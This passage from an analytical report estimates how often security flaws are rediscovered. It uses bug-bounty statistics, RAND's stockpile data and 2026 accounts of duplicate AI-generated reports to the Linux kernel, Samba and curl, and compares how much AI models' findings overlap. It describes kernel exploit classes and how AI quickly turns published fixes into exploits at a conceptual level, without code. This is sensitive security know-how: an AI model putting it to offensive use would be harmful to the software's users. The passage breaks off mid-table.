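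Herr and colleagues also found that about 20% of the rediscovered flaws in Chrome, and about 30% of those in Firefox and in Android, had three or more finders. The Poisson model, which assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that finders work independently, predicts about 7% for Chrome, 10% for Firefox and 15% for Android. So either some flaws are much easier to find than others, as Rescorla suspected, or the finders were not fully independent.

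### Allowing for searchers and time

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of these studies. It extends *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021), which covered only Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of Chrome's code. Atefi and colleagues collected 25,358 valid security reports about Chromium, from September 2008 to September 2022, and 6,066 about Firefox, from January 2012 to September 2022. They kept only the first report when one person had reported the same flaw several times, and they dropped Firefox duplicates that existed only because Mozilla, the browser's maker, had reopened an incomplete report under a new number.

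They then separated flaws in stable releases, which most people use, from flaws that affected only development releases, which mostly testers and bug hunters use.

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws rediscovered at least once | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
| Different outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
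| Average days from first report to patch | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

In the first row, Chromium's stable flaws were rediscovered twice as often as its development flaws, but they also had more opportunity to be. The stable releases had 6.6 times as many outside reporters, and their flaws stayed open 6.5 times as long after the first report. Multiplying the two gives about 43 times as much opportunity for a second find. By this crude estimate, a reporter working on a development release was about 20 times as likely to find a given flaw on a given day as one working on a stable release. The same calculation for Firefox makes development flaws about 1.4 times as easy to find.

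These multiples are rough because the reporter counts cover the whole study, not the people active at any one time. The counts also leave out Google's and Mozilla's own staff and tools, which filed more than half of the reports for each browser. Still, Atefi and colleagues agree on the direction of the difference, and infer that developers and testers remove many of the easy flaws before a release becomes stable.

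An analyst trying to count hidden actors would have the data in the first row of this table and perhaps the third, but not the second. A browser maker can at least count the people who report flaws to it. The analyst has no such count, and so cannot separate K from p.

Rediscoveries also cluster soon after a flaw is first reported. For each day after the first report, Atefi and colleagues calculated the share of still-unpatched flaws that someone rediscovered that day. The share fell quickly over the first few days and then levelled off into a long tail. Patching cannot explain the fall, because the calculation excluded patched flaws. They conclude that only a limited number of flaws are quick and easy to find, and that the others may stay hidden for a long time.

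They tested one other explanation for the early peak in stable releases. Bug hunters might save up flaws from development releases and report them once the release becomes stable, if that pays better. The researchers found no sign of such a premium in either browser's reward rules. They did not test another possible explanation, that flaws are easiest to find soon after programmers introduce them. Herr and colleagues saw the same bunching in Chrome and suggested that its open bug tracker may prompt people to look for similar flaws. If so, some of the early rediscoveries are not independent.

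Rediscoveries tend to come soon after the first discovery, so the first weeks of an embargo carry more risk for a maintainer than the later ones. Of the flaws in Herr and colleagues' Chrome data, 6.9% had a second finder within a month, 9.5% within three months and 10.2% within a year. For Android, the figures were 13.9%, 20.2% and 21.9%. Dividing the yearly rate by twelve would give less than 1% for Chrome's first month, about an eighth of the actual 6.9%.

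### Several rates from one bug tracker

Chromium's tracker contains 21,453 original reports and 3,905 duplicates. The duplicates make up 15% of all reports and are equal to 18% of the number of originals. Yet people rediscovered only 8.63% of the flaws in stable releases and 4.26% of those in development releases.

The main reason for the gap is probably that some flaws have several duplicate reports. Suppose a tracker has ten flaws, and six people report one of them while the other nine get one report each. The rediscovery rate is 10%, because one of the ten flaws was rediscovered. But five of the fifteen reports are duplicates, which is 33% of all reports and equal to 50% of the number of original reports. The Chromium figures also cover somewhat different sets of flaws, because only about half of the reports list the affected releases.

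The formula that converts a rediscovery rate into the average number of finders per flaw uses the share of flaws, not the share of reports. Entering 18% instead of 8.63% would raise the result from 0.18 to 0.39 finders per flaw and more than double the estimated number of searchers.

Rediscovery rates also vary with the severity of the flaws, but the pattern differs between datasets. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that the rediscovery rate was 16.9% for its most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two grades. In the browser data, critical flaws were among the most often rediscovered. Atefi and colleagues think this is partly because critical flaws earn the largest rewards and so attract more hunters. Both patterns could be real, since severe flaws may be harder to find and also more sought after.

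Rates also vary from year to year. Atefi and colleagues' annual counts for Firefox include 40 duplicates for every 100 original reports in 2017 but only 10 in 2021. Some of this fall may be an artefact, because the researchers had to leave out flaws whose pages were not public. But if the ratio could change fourfold before AI tools were common, a similar rise in one programme today would not by itself show that AI caused it.

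### A secret stockpile compared with public finds

All the rates so far come from people who told a vendor what they had found. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, obtained much rarer data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They measured how many of the underlying flaws outsiders had since discovered and made public. For a given stockpile, the share was about 5.7% after a year and under 1% for periods of 90 days or less. More than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown at the time of the study.

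RAND's 5.7% is further below the bounty figures than it looks, because it measures the risk to a single finder rather than a rediscovery rate. In the simple model, Chrome's 10.8% rediscovery rate corresponds to a single-finder risk of about 20%. Herr and colleagues attributed most of the gap to differences in data and method, but they still disagreed with RAND's figures, especially the 90-day figure.

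The private group kept flaws that it could exploit, and about 60% of them were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. A bounty programme instead accepts any flaw that qualifies, including shallow ones that many people find. It also offers everyone the same rewards for flaws in the same products, so its reporters should find the same flaws more often than two strangers with different aims would.

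The two methods also measure the time to rediscovery differently. Suppose a second person finds a flaw ten days after the first and tells the vendor. A bug tracker records the duplicate on day ten. RAND's data doesn't show it until the flaw becomes public, usually when the patch comes out, and for stable Chromium releases patching took 81 days on average. Even a prompt rediscovery would therefore often miss a 90-day cutoff, which probably explains part of the figure of under 1%. But patching lowers the number of duplicates in a bug tracker because it ends further reports, whereas a flaw in a secret stockpile can be rediscovered years later.

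The age of the flaws in a stockpile matters too. Ablon and Bogart estimate that about a quarter of exploits survive no more than a year and a half after the private group first finds the flaw. A steady 5.7% a year would remove only about 8% in that time. One likely reason is that a stockpile includes old flaws that everyone else has overlooked for years, and these are probably harder to find than new ones. For an agency that has just found a flaw, 5.7% may therefore understate the risk over the coming year.

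RAND's comparison is more relevant to hidden actors than duplicates in a bounty programme, which show that two people who report flaws can find the same one. RAND measured how often the public found flaws that someone else had kept secret, which is roughly what an intelligence agency wants to know about its own secrets. But only one side of the comparison was hidden, so the data would miss a rival who also kept a flaw secret. Ablon (2017) notes in slides about the study, *Zero Days Thousands Of Nights*, that comparing several private collections would be ideal.

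The nearest thing to that comparison came from a leak of NSA hacking tools by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. Herr and colleagues mention that one of five serious flaws in the leak had already turned up in someone else's attacks and been patched. The rate is 20%, but with only five flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 72%. Nobody outside the agency knows how the leaked flaws compare with the rest of its stock.

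The flaws that attackers find also differ from those that bug hunters find, which makes either group a poor stand-in for the other. Atefi and colleagues used a US government list and comments in the bug trackers to identify 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. All 37 Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 79% of the flaws that outsiders reported, as expected given that attackers need a version their victims use. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26% of those that outsiders reported. The most common kind of mistake among the exploited flaws, mishandling the limits of a block of memory, was also very common in outsiders' reports. But XPConnect, the Firefox component with the most exploited flaws, seldom appeared in those reports. With only 18 cases, this could be chance. If it isn't, bug hunters may often find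 the same flaws as one another but seldom look where attackers do.

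## Duplicate bug reports since AI tools became common

In the spring of 2026, maintainers of several large open-source projects began to say publicly that different people were sending them the same security flaws. Most of their accounts are a few sentences on a mailing list. The maintainers agree that duplicates are now frequent, but only one account includes an estimate of the share of flaws reported more than once.

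### What maintainers have seen

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a private mailing list for security reports. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle them, described the list's traffic in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted on 3 April. About two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. Over the past year that had risen to about ten a week, and Tarreau put the whole increase down to "AI slop", meaning plausible-looking reports of flaws that don't exist. Since the start of 2026 the list had received five to ten reports a day, and most were correct. The team was also seeing duplicate reports every day, in which two people using possibly different tools found the same flaw, which Tarreau said "never happened before".

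One duplicate a day among five to ten reports is a share of 10% to 20%. Duplicates made up 15% of all reports in Chromium's tracker from 2008 to 2022, so the kernel's share may be ordinary. Volume alone could produce daily duplicates, since twenty times as many reports would include twenty times as many duplicates if the share stayed the same. But if Tarreau meant "never" literally, the share has risen too. At Chromium's share, two or three reports a week would have produced about 20 duplicates a year, and he would surely have noticed them.

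Linus Torvalds, the creator and lead developer of Linux, complained about the same list in mid-May. In a release announcement that GamingOnLinux reprinted, he called the list almost unmanageable, with "enormous duplication" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. He gave no figures, but said maintainers were spending their time forwarding reports or replying that someone had fixed the flaw a week or a month ago. Torvalds also blamed the list's privacy, because reporters cannot see what others have already sent. On a public tracker, some of those people would have found the earlier report and sent nothing. A private list therefore records rediscoveries that a public tracker would miss, so their duplicate rates are not directly comparable.

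Other maintainers were discussing whether embargoes still made sense. Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation had written in late April that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model. Lang (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that Red Hat's cryptography team had seen several independent groups using language models report the same issue while it was still under embargo. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, saw duplicates from different groups within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Neither Lang nor Kroah-Hartman said how many flaws had duplicate reports, or out of how many in total.

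The only estimate of a proportion came from Samba, free software that lets Linux and Windows machines share files. On 21 May, in the same discussion, Bagnall (2026) wrote that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reaching the project more than once. In the simple model, a rediscovery rate of one third means about 0.76 finders per flaw, roughly four times the 0.18 implied by Chromium's 8.63%. The comparison is loose because Bagnall gave an impression rather than a count, and did not say how many bugs he had in mind or over what period. If the true proportion were between a quarter and a half, the average number of finders would be between 0.55 and 1.26. Without an earlier figure for Samba, we can't tell how much of this duplication is new.

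Bagnall also thought that the invalid reports were "all invalid in their own ways". If that holds elsewhere, two people who report the same thing are probably both right. False reports would also lower duplicates as a share of all reports, so that share would rise when the false reports stopped, even if people rediscovered real flaws no more often than before.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a more extreme case. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone buy from an online store without paying. The vendor told him that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. If flaws averaged 0.76 finders each and were all equally easy to find, fewer than one in a billion would have eleven. So either this flaw was far easier to find than most, or something had led many people to it. A staff member who sorts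 such reports told Anand that once someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, near-identical reports follow within days. Anand picked the case because it was striking, so it can't be used to estimate a typical rate.

One participant in the mailing-list discussion, ROI AI (2026), posting from a company's sales address, disagreed that duplicates were common and had seen "little evidence" of them. The poster had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or a duplicate. If the project had answered every report, this would be modest evidence against a high duplicate rate. With 0.76 finders per flaw, about 30% of valid reports would be duplicates, and twelve valid reports would include no duplicates only about 1% of the time. At Chromium's rate of 15%, this would happen about 14% of the time.

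But the project may not have answered the report. Bachmeyer (2026), replying to the poster, pointed out that many maintainers now discard AI-written reports and have probably stopped telling people that their reports were invalid. A reporter who gets no reply therefore cannot tell whether the flaw was new or the report was ignored. Bachmeyer also questioned the poster's suggestion that duplicates are a good guide to which flaws matter most, since they may only show which flaws are easiest to find.

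The file-transfer project curl has received both slop and duplicate reports. In his October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said that the project stopped paying for reports on 1 February after a flood of invented flaws, and that reports then came back "high quality in large volumes". He attributes duplicates to more than one person running the same tools. His charts, which run to September, show the time between reports and the shares that were slop or proved to be real vulnerabilities, but not the share that were duplicates. Even a complete count of duplicates would be hard to interpret as a trend, because within a year curl withdrew its rewards and, in the summer, suspended vulnerability reporting for a month. Either change could have altered who reported and when.

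### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

The best-documented collision of the year involved a flaw in the Linux kernel and three people, each of whom had a different starting point.

On 29 April 2026 the security company Theori disclosed a Linux flaw called Copy Fail. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that the flaw let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Its finders had used an AI scan that took about an hour. The flaw affected the page cache, where Linux keeps copies of files in memory for faster reading. An attacker who can overwrite the cached copy of a trusted program can change what the program does without changing the file on disk.

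Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, started looking for related flaws. Kim's *Dirty Frag* calls Copy Fail "the motivation for starting this research". He found two more ways to overwrite the page cache. Both make the kernel decrypt incoming network data in place, on top of a cached file. One was in ESP, which handles encrypted network traffic, and the other in RxRPC, a protocol used by a networked file system. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), he reported them privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April. He also posted patches to the public mailing list where networking developers review changes.

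Nine hours after Kim reported the ESP flaw, Kuan-Ting Chen reported it too, with a program that reproduced it. On 4 May Chen proposed the kind of fix that the kernel's developers eventually adopted. On 7 May Kim gave the details to a private list for Linux distributions, under an embargo until 12 May. The same day a developer known as SiCk published a working exploit for the ESP flaw. The distributions agreed that secrecy was now pointless, so Kim published everything, although most of them had no patch ready.

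Several accounts treated SiCk's exploit as another discovery. The Decoder wrote that third parties had independently found the same class of flaw, and iTnews put "parallel bug discovery" in its headline. But *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) says that the fix was already public and that another researcher, Brad Spengler, had publicly remarked that it looked like Copy Fail. By this account, SiCk read the fix, worked out what it was repairing and wrote the exploit, without contact with the people under embargo or access to Kim's work. SiCk told iTnews that this took no AI. James (2026), a developer of the Gentoo distribution, thanked SiCk for correcting the record and said that the episode showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

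SiCk therefore derived the exploit from Kim's and Chen's work, so it does not count as a rediscovery, even though SiCk broke no promise and copied nobody's code. Kim's discovery was original, but he knew what kind of mistake to look for because Copy Fail had been disclosed.

Chen's report is harder to classify. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) calls it independent, as does *Dirty Frag* (Laovakul and Pawanawiwat, 2026), which reconstructs the timeline from public archives. Neither explains what led Chen to the flaw. The timeline in *Dirty Frag* puts Kim's ESP patch on the public list on the same day as both reports, so Chen could have seen it first, though there is no evidence of this. Even if Chen had not seen it, Copy Fail may have prompted Chen's report, as it prompted Kim's.

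The timing makes a shared cause very likely. The vulnerable ESP code dates from January 2017. If two people had found the flaw independently at random times in the nine years since, their reports would have had about a 1 in 4,500 chance of arriving within nine hours of each other. People retell this case because of the coincidence, so it is not typical, but chance is still a poor explanation for it.

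An analyst who counted everyone with a working attack would give the ESP flaw three finders. Excluding SiCk would leave two, and also doubting Chen's independence would leave one, meaning no rediscovery. A simple tally of duplicates would not show how much the count depends on these choices. The details are available here only because the people involved published their accounts.

On 13 May, James (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, passed on an announcement that William Bowling and a team called V12 had found a separate flaw in the same part of the kernel as Dirty Frag. Each disclosure seems to have led more people to search the same area. The rediscovery rate there in early May was probably much higher than in the rest of the kernel, so an analyst who extrapolated from it would greatly overestimate how many people were searching elsewhere.

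AI may also make derived finds more common. In a quick test, jefftk gave the published ESP fix to three AI models and asked whether it looked like a security patch, and all three identified it as one. When he gave them only the changed lines, without the description, the answers were a confident yes, a probable yes and a probable no. He ran each test once and included no ordinary changes for comparison, so the models might have flagged harmless changes too. Still, if a model can screen each change with little effort, more people will learn of a flaw from its fix, and some may report it as their own discovery.

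### Flaws that maintainers already knew about

Anthropic's Project Glasswing could supply a much larger sample, because the company has kept a record of thousands of findings. On the project's public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
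| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Measuring rediscovery requires knowing how many of the 5,087 reported flaws the maintainers had already heard about from someone else. The dashboard does not give that total. Anthropic's count of confirmed flaws includes flaws that it later learned someone else had already reported, but it does not list them separately. An acknowledgement means only that the maintainer replied, so it does not show whether the flaw was already known.

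The labels in the ledger behind these totals are of limited use for counting independent rediscoveries. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "duplicate" entry as one that matches another of the company's own findings. A "withdrawn" entry may have matched a flaw that was already known, or Anthropic may have retracted it or edited its details. In November the company lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings. If a maintainer received two such reports, both came from the same finder, and counting them as independent would repeat the error that Google's automatic crash reports introduced into early counts for Chrome.

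The closest evidence comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security-data company VulnCheck. Garrity examined the project's ledger about five months in and found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The ledger then had 2,736 entries, but most were still secret, and Garrity did not say how many were published. If the published findings were roughly the 202 marked as fixed, the share already patched would be about 9%, close to the older browser rates. That denominator is a guess, and the agreement may be accidental.

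The count of 18 could also be too high or too low. It may include flaws that maintainers removed while rewriting code, without anyone having found them, and it would leave out any flaw that someone had reported but nobody had yet patched. Anthropic wrote in May that once its reviewers confirm a flaw, they check for an existing fix before writing to the maintainers, which keeps some collisions from becoming duplicate reports. The company also sends some findings without that review when maintainers ask for them, and by November these made up 3,225 of the 5,087. Garrity expects more collisions as the backlog ages, because the longer Anthropic holds a finding, the more time other people have to find the same flaw.

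Academic researchers face the same gap. In *MobileCyBench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 13 Android apps and reported 23 flaws that were not in any public record, 12 of which maintainers confirmed. They explain in an appendix that maintainers also receive private reports that outsiders cannot see, so any of these flaws might already have been known. They counted a flaw as confirmed even if a maintainer said someone had reported it before, and they do not claim to have found any of the 12 first. They do not say how many of the confirmed flaws maintainers identified as duplicates, so it could be anywhere from none to all 12.

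Finders generally learn that someone else reported the same bug only if a maintainer tells them. The data needed to count duplicates is therefore mostly in maintainers' private inboxes, and the maintainers who complain about duplicates have little time to count them.

### Why duplicates may have become more common

Suppose that the share of flaws with more than one finder really has risen. Either K, the number of searchers, or p, each one's chance of finding a given flaw, could have grown. For people who use AI, p has two parts. A model may miss a flaw on one run and find it on another, so p depends both on how good the model is and on how many runs the searcher pays for. If each run has a small chance q of finding the flaw, and the runs are independent, then n runs find it with a chance of about nq. The average number of finders is then

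λ ≈ K × n × q.

Multiplying any of the three by four has nearly the same effect:

| | Searchers (K) | Runs each (n) | Chance per run (q) | Flaws found by more than one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10 | 0.1% | just under 10% |
| Four times as many searchers | 80 | 10 | 0.1% | about a third |
| A model four times as good | 20 | 10 | 0.4% | about a third |
| Four times the spending | 20 | 40 | 0.1% | about a third |
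| Twice the searchers, twice the spending | 40 | 20 | 0.1% | about a third |

(The numbers are invented. Real runs of one model tend to miss the same flaws, so extra spending probably buys less than this.)

Some evidence supports each explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite the bounty company HackerOne, whose volume of reports more than doubled between February and May 2026. New searchers could explain that increase, but so could the same people sending more reports. None of the maintainers quoted above said how many different people were writing to them.

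Better models probably account for a good part of the change. In the middle stage of Tarreau's figures, AI had increased the number of reports to about ten a week but had added only slop. Many people were evidently running AI tools on the kernel by then, yet duplicates began to appear daily only after most reports were correct. The curl project also went from slop to accurate reports. This order is what one would expect if existing searchers' tools improved, although good tools also attract new searchers.

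The effect of spending is the hardest to isolate. Epoch AI pointed to this effect when it reviewed the flaws Mythos Preview had found. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla ran both searches, so an increase in K cannot explain the difference. But outsiders don't know how much computing Mozilla used each time, so they cannot tell how much of the difference came from a better model and how much from a bigger search. The resources needed to find a flaw also vary widely. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) puts the cost of finding a vulnerability worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, whereas the scan that found Copy Fail took an hour.

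Duplicates can also increase without any change in K, n or q. When maintainers fall behind, flaws stay open longer and more people have time to report each one. Stenberg says that a single report can take hours or days to assess, so a surge in reports can lengthen the queue and produce more duplicates. AI also writes the report, so people who would once have found a flaw and not bothered to tell anyone may now report it.

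Some maintainers suspected a more direct link, in which a secret flaw that one user shares with a model later shows up in its answers to another user. Stanley suggested keeping patches for embargoed flaws away from language models. Greg Dahlman, another developer, replied that embargoes on these lists last at most 14 days, much less time than it takes to train a new model. He thought the real cause was that flaws had become easier to find.

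People did not need restricted models to produce these duplicates. Tarreau's comment was public four days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and he was describing reports that had been arriving since January. Most of the people who sent them were presumably using models that anyone could buy or download. The duplicates are therefore evidence that many people have access to capable public tools, but they are much weaker evidence about how many developers have built something as strong as Mythos Preview, or how many hostile groups are using it.

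The cause may not matter much to maintainers. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, June 2026) argues that security reports used to deserve special treatment because they offered scarce insight and kept it confidential. Valsorda, who once led security for the Go programming language, thinks the insight is no longer scarce because language models are as good as almost any security researcher, and both maintainers and attackers can run them. He says the hard part is deciding which possible flaws are real, and that a stranger's report does little to help with that. He admits in a footnote that saying "anyone" can run such models is an exaggeration, but he expects open models to catch up within one to three months.

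Valsorda advises maintainers to concentrate on sorting findings and fixing flaws quickly. He reasons that because capable tools are widespread, other people can find the same flaws. Anyone estimating how widespread the tools are has to reason in the opposite direction, and cannot use his conclusion as separate evidence.

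## How far AI systems overlap when given the same code

Duplicate reports show only the product of the number of searchers and each one's chance of finding a given flaw (p). A controlled test can separate the two, because the experimenter knows how many AI models searched the same code and can work out p from how much their findings overlap. If the code's flaws are already known, p is the share of them that a model finds. Several groups ran such tests in 2026, and their results imply values of p from zero to about 80%, depending on the model, the software around it, the hints it gets and which flaws the testers count.

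### Three models on three projects

In November 2026 Echo, a company that sells hardened versions of open-source software, compared two closed models, Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, with GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model that anyone can download. Each model searched two Java libraries and one JavaScript package once, using the same vulnerability-hunting framework (Smith, 2026, *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*). Echo chose popular libraries whose main purpose is to read data from untrusted sources.

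The models first raised 446 possible findings. According to Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems in code an attacker cannot reach. That left 121 distinct potential issues. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), which reprints Echo's announcement, reports that 100 of these were each found by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three.

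In one case, only Mythos found that a 512-byte input could crash any service that used the JavaScript package to add files to an archive. Echo researcher Yuval Saggie told Smith that GLM-5.3 never opened the relevant code, while GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for a different kind of attack.

Chao's formula gives an estimate of what all three models missed:

2/3 × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 167 issues,

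which makes about 288 in total. The three models made 143 finds between them (100 + 2 × 20 + 3), or about 48 each, so on average each model had about a 17% chance of finding a given issue. Echo's announcement does not give a total for each model, so p cannot be calculated for them separately. Sampling error alone puts the total between roughly 210 and 420 issues, and the average p between 11% and 22%. Chao's formula also tends to underestimate what remains, so the true p is probably lower.

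Saggie concluded that attackers and defenders who use different models may see almost entirely different weaknesses. That may be true, but the results could also occur if the models had no different specialities. If three equally good searchers each found a random 17% of 288 issues, all three would have about one issue in common, which is what Echo observed. Echo ran each model only once per project, so its results don't show whether a second Mythos run would have found more of the same issues as the first than GLM-5.3 did.

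Some of the 121 issues were not real flaws. The models rated 55 of them High or Critical, and Echo tried to exploit each of those. It confirmed 31 at that severity, found that 11 worked but did less damage than their ratings implied, and could not get 13 to work. GLM-5.3 wrote all the exploits, including those for competing models' findings. If only one model had reported each of the 13 failed issues, removing them would raise the average p only to about 19%. But Echo did not try to exploit the other 66 issues, so some of those may also be false.

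In Echo's test, the models often agreed on things that were not flaws. All three had agreed on eight of the original findings, and Echo's filtering removed seven of those. Bagnall's impression at Samba, by contrast, suggested that duplicate reports are usually right.

Contrast Security published a similar result in August in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026). Three AI scanners agreed on 5% of their findings in one codebase, and one scanner run three times on identical code reproduced only 17% of its findings. Both companies have a commercial interest in these results, since Contrast sells application security software and Echo sells a service that runs several models over the same code. Markovic does not say how many of the findings were real, so the 5% can't be converted into a value of p. The 17% is still a useful comparison, because a scanner whose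 findings vary this much between runs is unlikely to match other scanners often.

### One system run many times

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, studied repeated runs in much more detail. Their IBM system, BugStone-E2E, turns past security fixes into rules about dangerous code. It lists every place in a program that matches a rule, discards the clearly harmless ones, and has a language model judge the rest. The researchers scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with the small model gpt-5-mini, giving it the same 8,115 places to judge each time.

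Each of the ten runs reported between 125 and 147 locations as faulty, and together they reported 243 different locations. Of these, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. An average run reported 55% of the 243. Wu and colleagues used Chao's formula to estimate that the system would report about 302 locations given enough runs. They did not test whether the 243 were real vulnerabilities, so the experiment measures how consistent the model's judgments are.

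No single value of p fits these results. If every location had a 55% chance of appearing in each run, fewer than one of the 243 would be expected to appear in all ten runs, and about one would appear in exactly one. In fact, 56 appeared in all ten and 55 in exactly one. The model finds some locations reliably and others only by chance.

This also limits what a searcher gains by paying for more runs. If each run independently had a 55% chance of finding each location, three runs would together find 91% of the locations. In the experiment, three runs found 76% on average, and five found 86%. Echo spent $303 on its Mythos runs and $22 on GLM-5.3. A searcher could therefore run GLM-5.3 about 14 times for the price of Mythos, but the later runs would mostly find the same locations as the earlier ones.

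Some models agreed closely when they judged the same list of code locations. One gpt-5-mini run included 78% of what GPT-5.5 reported and 78% of what GPT-5.6 Sol reported, about the same as the 79% it included of another gpt-5-mini run's reports. Other models reported far fewer locations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported only eight. BugStone-E2E tells the model where to look, which probably explains much of the agreement. Far fewer findings recurred when Wu and colleagues scanned Pillow ten times with OpenAI's Codex security tool, which divides up the work differently.

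Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, had 24 AI systems search the same code for security flaws. Each system was a model paired with a harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and files to inspect. They ran each system twice on about 150 source files from a program that passes requests to AI models. The program's flaws were not public at the time. They then removed duplicates, had a second model review the findings and ran working demonstrations of them, which left 265 confirmed flaws.

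The Jaccard index measures the overlap between a system's two runs. It is the number of flaws found in both runs divided by the number found in at least one. GPT-5.6 Sol found 101 flaws in one run and 89 in the other, with 70 in common. That makes 120 different flaws, so its index is 70/120, or 0.58. Across the 24 systems, the index ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. Both extremes came from weak models that found few flaws, and the other 22 systems were between 0.41 and 0.62.

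Estimating p from these repeat runs alone would overstate it. The Lincoln-Petersen formula applied to GPT-5.6 Sol's two runs gives 101 × 89 / 70 ≈ 128 flaws in the program, so each run seems to have found about 74% of them. But the 24 systems together found 265, and Sol's average run found only 36% of those. An estimate from two runs of the same model mostly counts the flaws that model is good at finding. An analyst who used 74% as p would estimate about half as many searchers as one who used 36%.

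Each system's average run found between 4% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and 46% (GLM-5.3) of the 265 flaws, with a mean of 26% across the 24 systems. These figures are somewhat too high, because the program surely has flaws that none of the 48 runs found. The most productive system used a model that anyone can download. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* reports that a small Qwen model on a laptop produced about as many findings as Claude Opus 4.6 on two applications. In those two tests at least, downloadable models found as much as closed ones, so the actors who run them, whom no company can count, may have a *p* as high as anyone's.

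The number of flaws a model finds also depends on its instructions. Galea Curmi and Wilde first asked four of the models to look for vulnerabilities, then gave them a long prompt with categories of flaw and advice on avoiding false alarms. With the long prompt, GLM-5.1 went from 30.5 confirmed flaws per run to 71.5, while GPT-5.5 went only from 80 to 86.5. Two people who download the same model but prompt it differently may therefore have very different chances of finding a given flaw.

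### The chance of finding flaws that other people found

The flaws most relevant to estimating rediscovery are those that somebody else found independently. Wu and colleagues could check for these because they had chosen old versions of their targets. People had since disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in the version of Pillow they used. A typical run of BugStone-E2E reported one of the 21, about 5%, even though it reported 55% of everything the ten runs found. The ten runs together reported four. More runs could have added at most one, because the system had ruled out or never listed the other 16 before the model received any input. Eight of those 16 were kinds of mistakes for which the system had no rule.

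The researchers did a larger test on wolfSSL, an encryption library, using 64 vulnerabilities that its developers disclosed after the version under test:

| System | Model | Vulnerabilities found, out of 64 | Total findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugStone-E2E | gpt-5-mini | 33 (52%) | 103 |
| OpenAI's Codex security tool | GPT-5.5 | 22 (34%) | 52 |
| Anthropic's open-source harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 (23%) | 26 or fewer |
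| Visa's harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 (5%) | 26 or fewer |

The last two systems used the same model, yet one found five times as many of the vulnerabilities as the other. IBM's researchers tested their own system against competitors, and theirs had more chances to match a known vulnerability because it reported the most findings. They counted a match whenever a finding named the right file and function, even if it described the flaw incorrectly. These four systems and a second version of BugStone-E2E all missed the same 21 of the 64 vulnerabilities.

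Results also depend on the kind of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested access-control mistakes that let one user reach another's data. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2% of the known flaws, the most of any model run without Semgrep's own tools. Mythos found 13.9% and ranked fifteenth of seventeen. Semgrep, which sells code scanners, could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's harness, so it could not separate the model's weaknesses from the harness's. Still, a model known for breaking into operating systems is evidently not always good at finding other kinds of flaws.

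### Searching for the Mythos flaws with help

Several groups have tested whether other models can find the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous. The groups gave the models very different amounts of help, which may explain why their results seem to conflict.

In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) chose six flaws with public fixes: one each in OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux, and three in the video software FFmpeg. They gave each model the source file that contained the flaw (two files for FreeBSD), but no description of the flaw, and let it try three times. An attempt counted as a success only if the model identified the right mistake and explained how an attacker could trigger it.

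| Flaw | GPT-5.5 | "Claude Opus 4.7" | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
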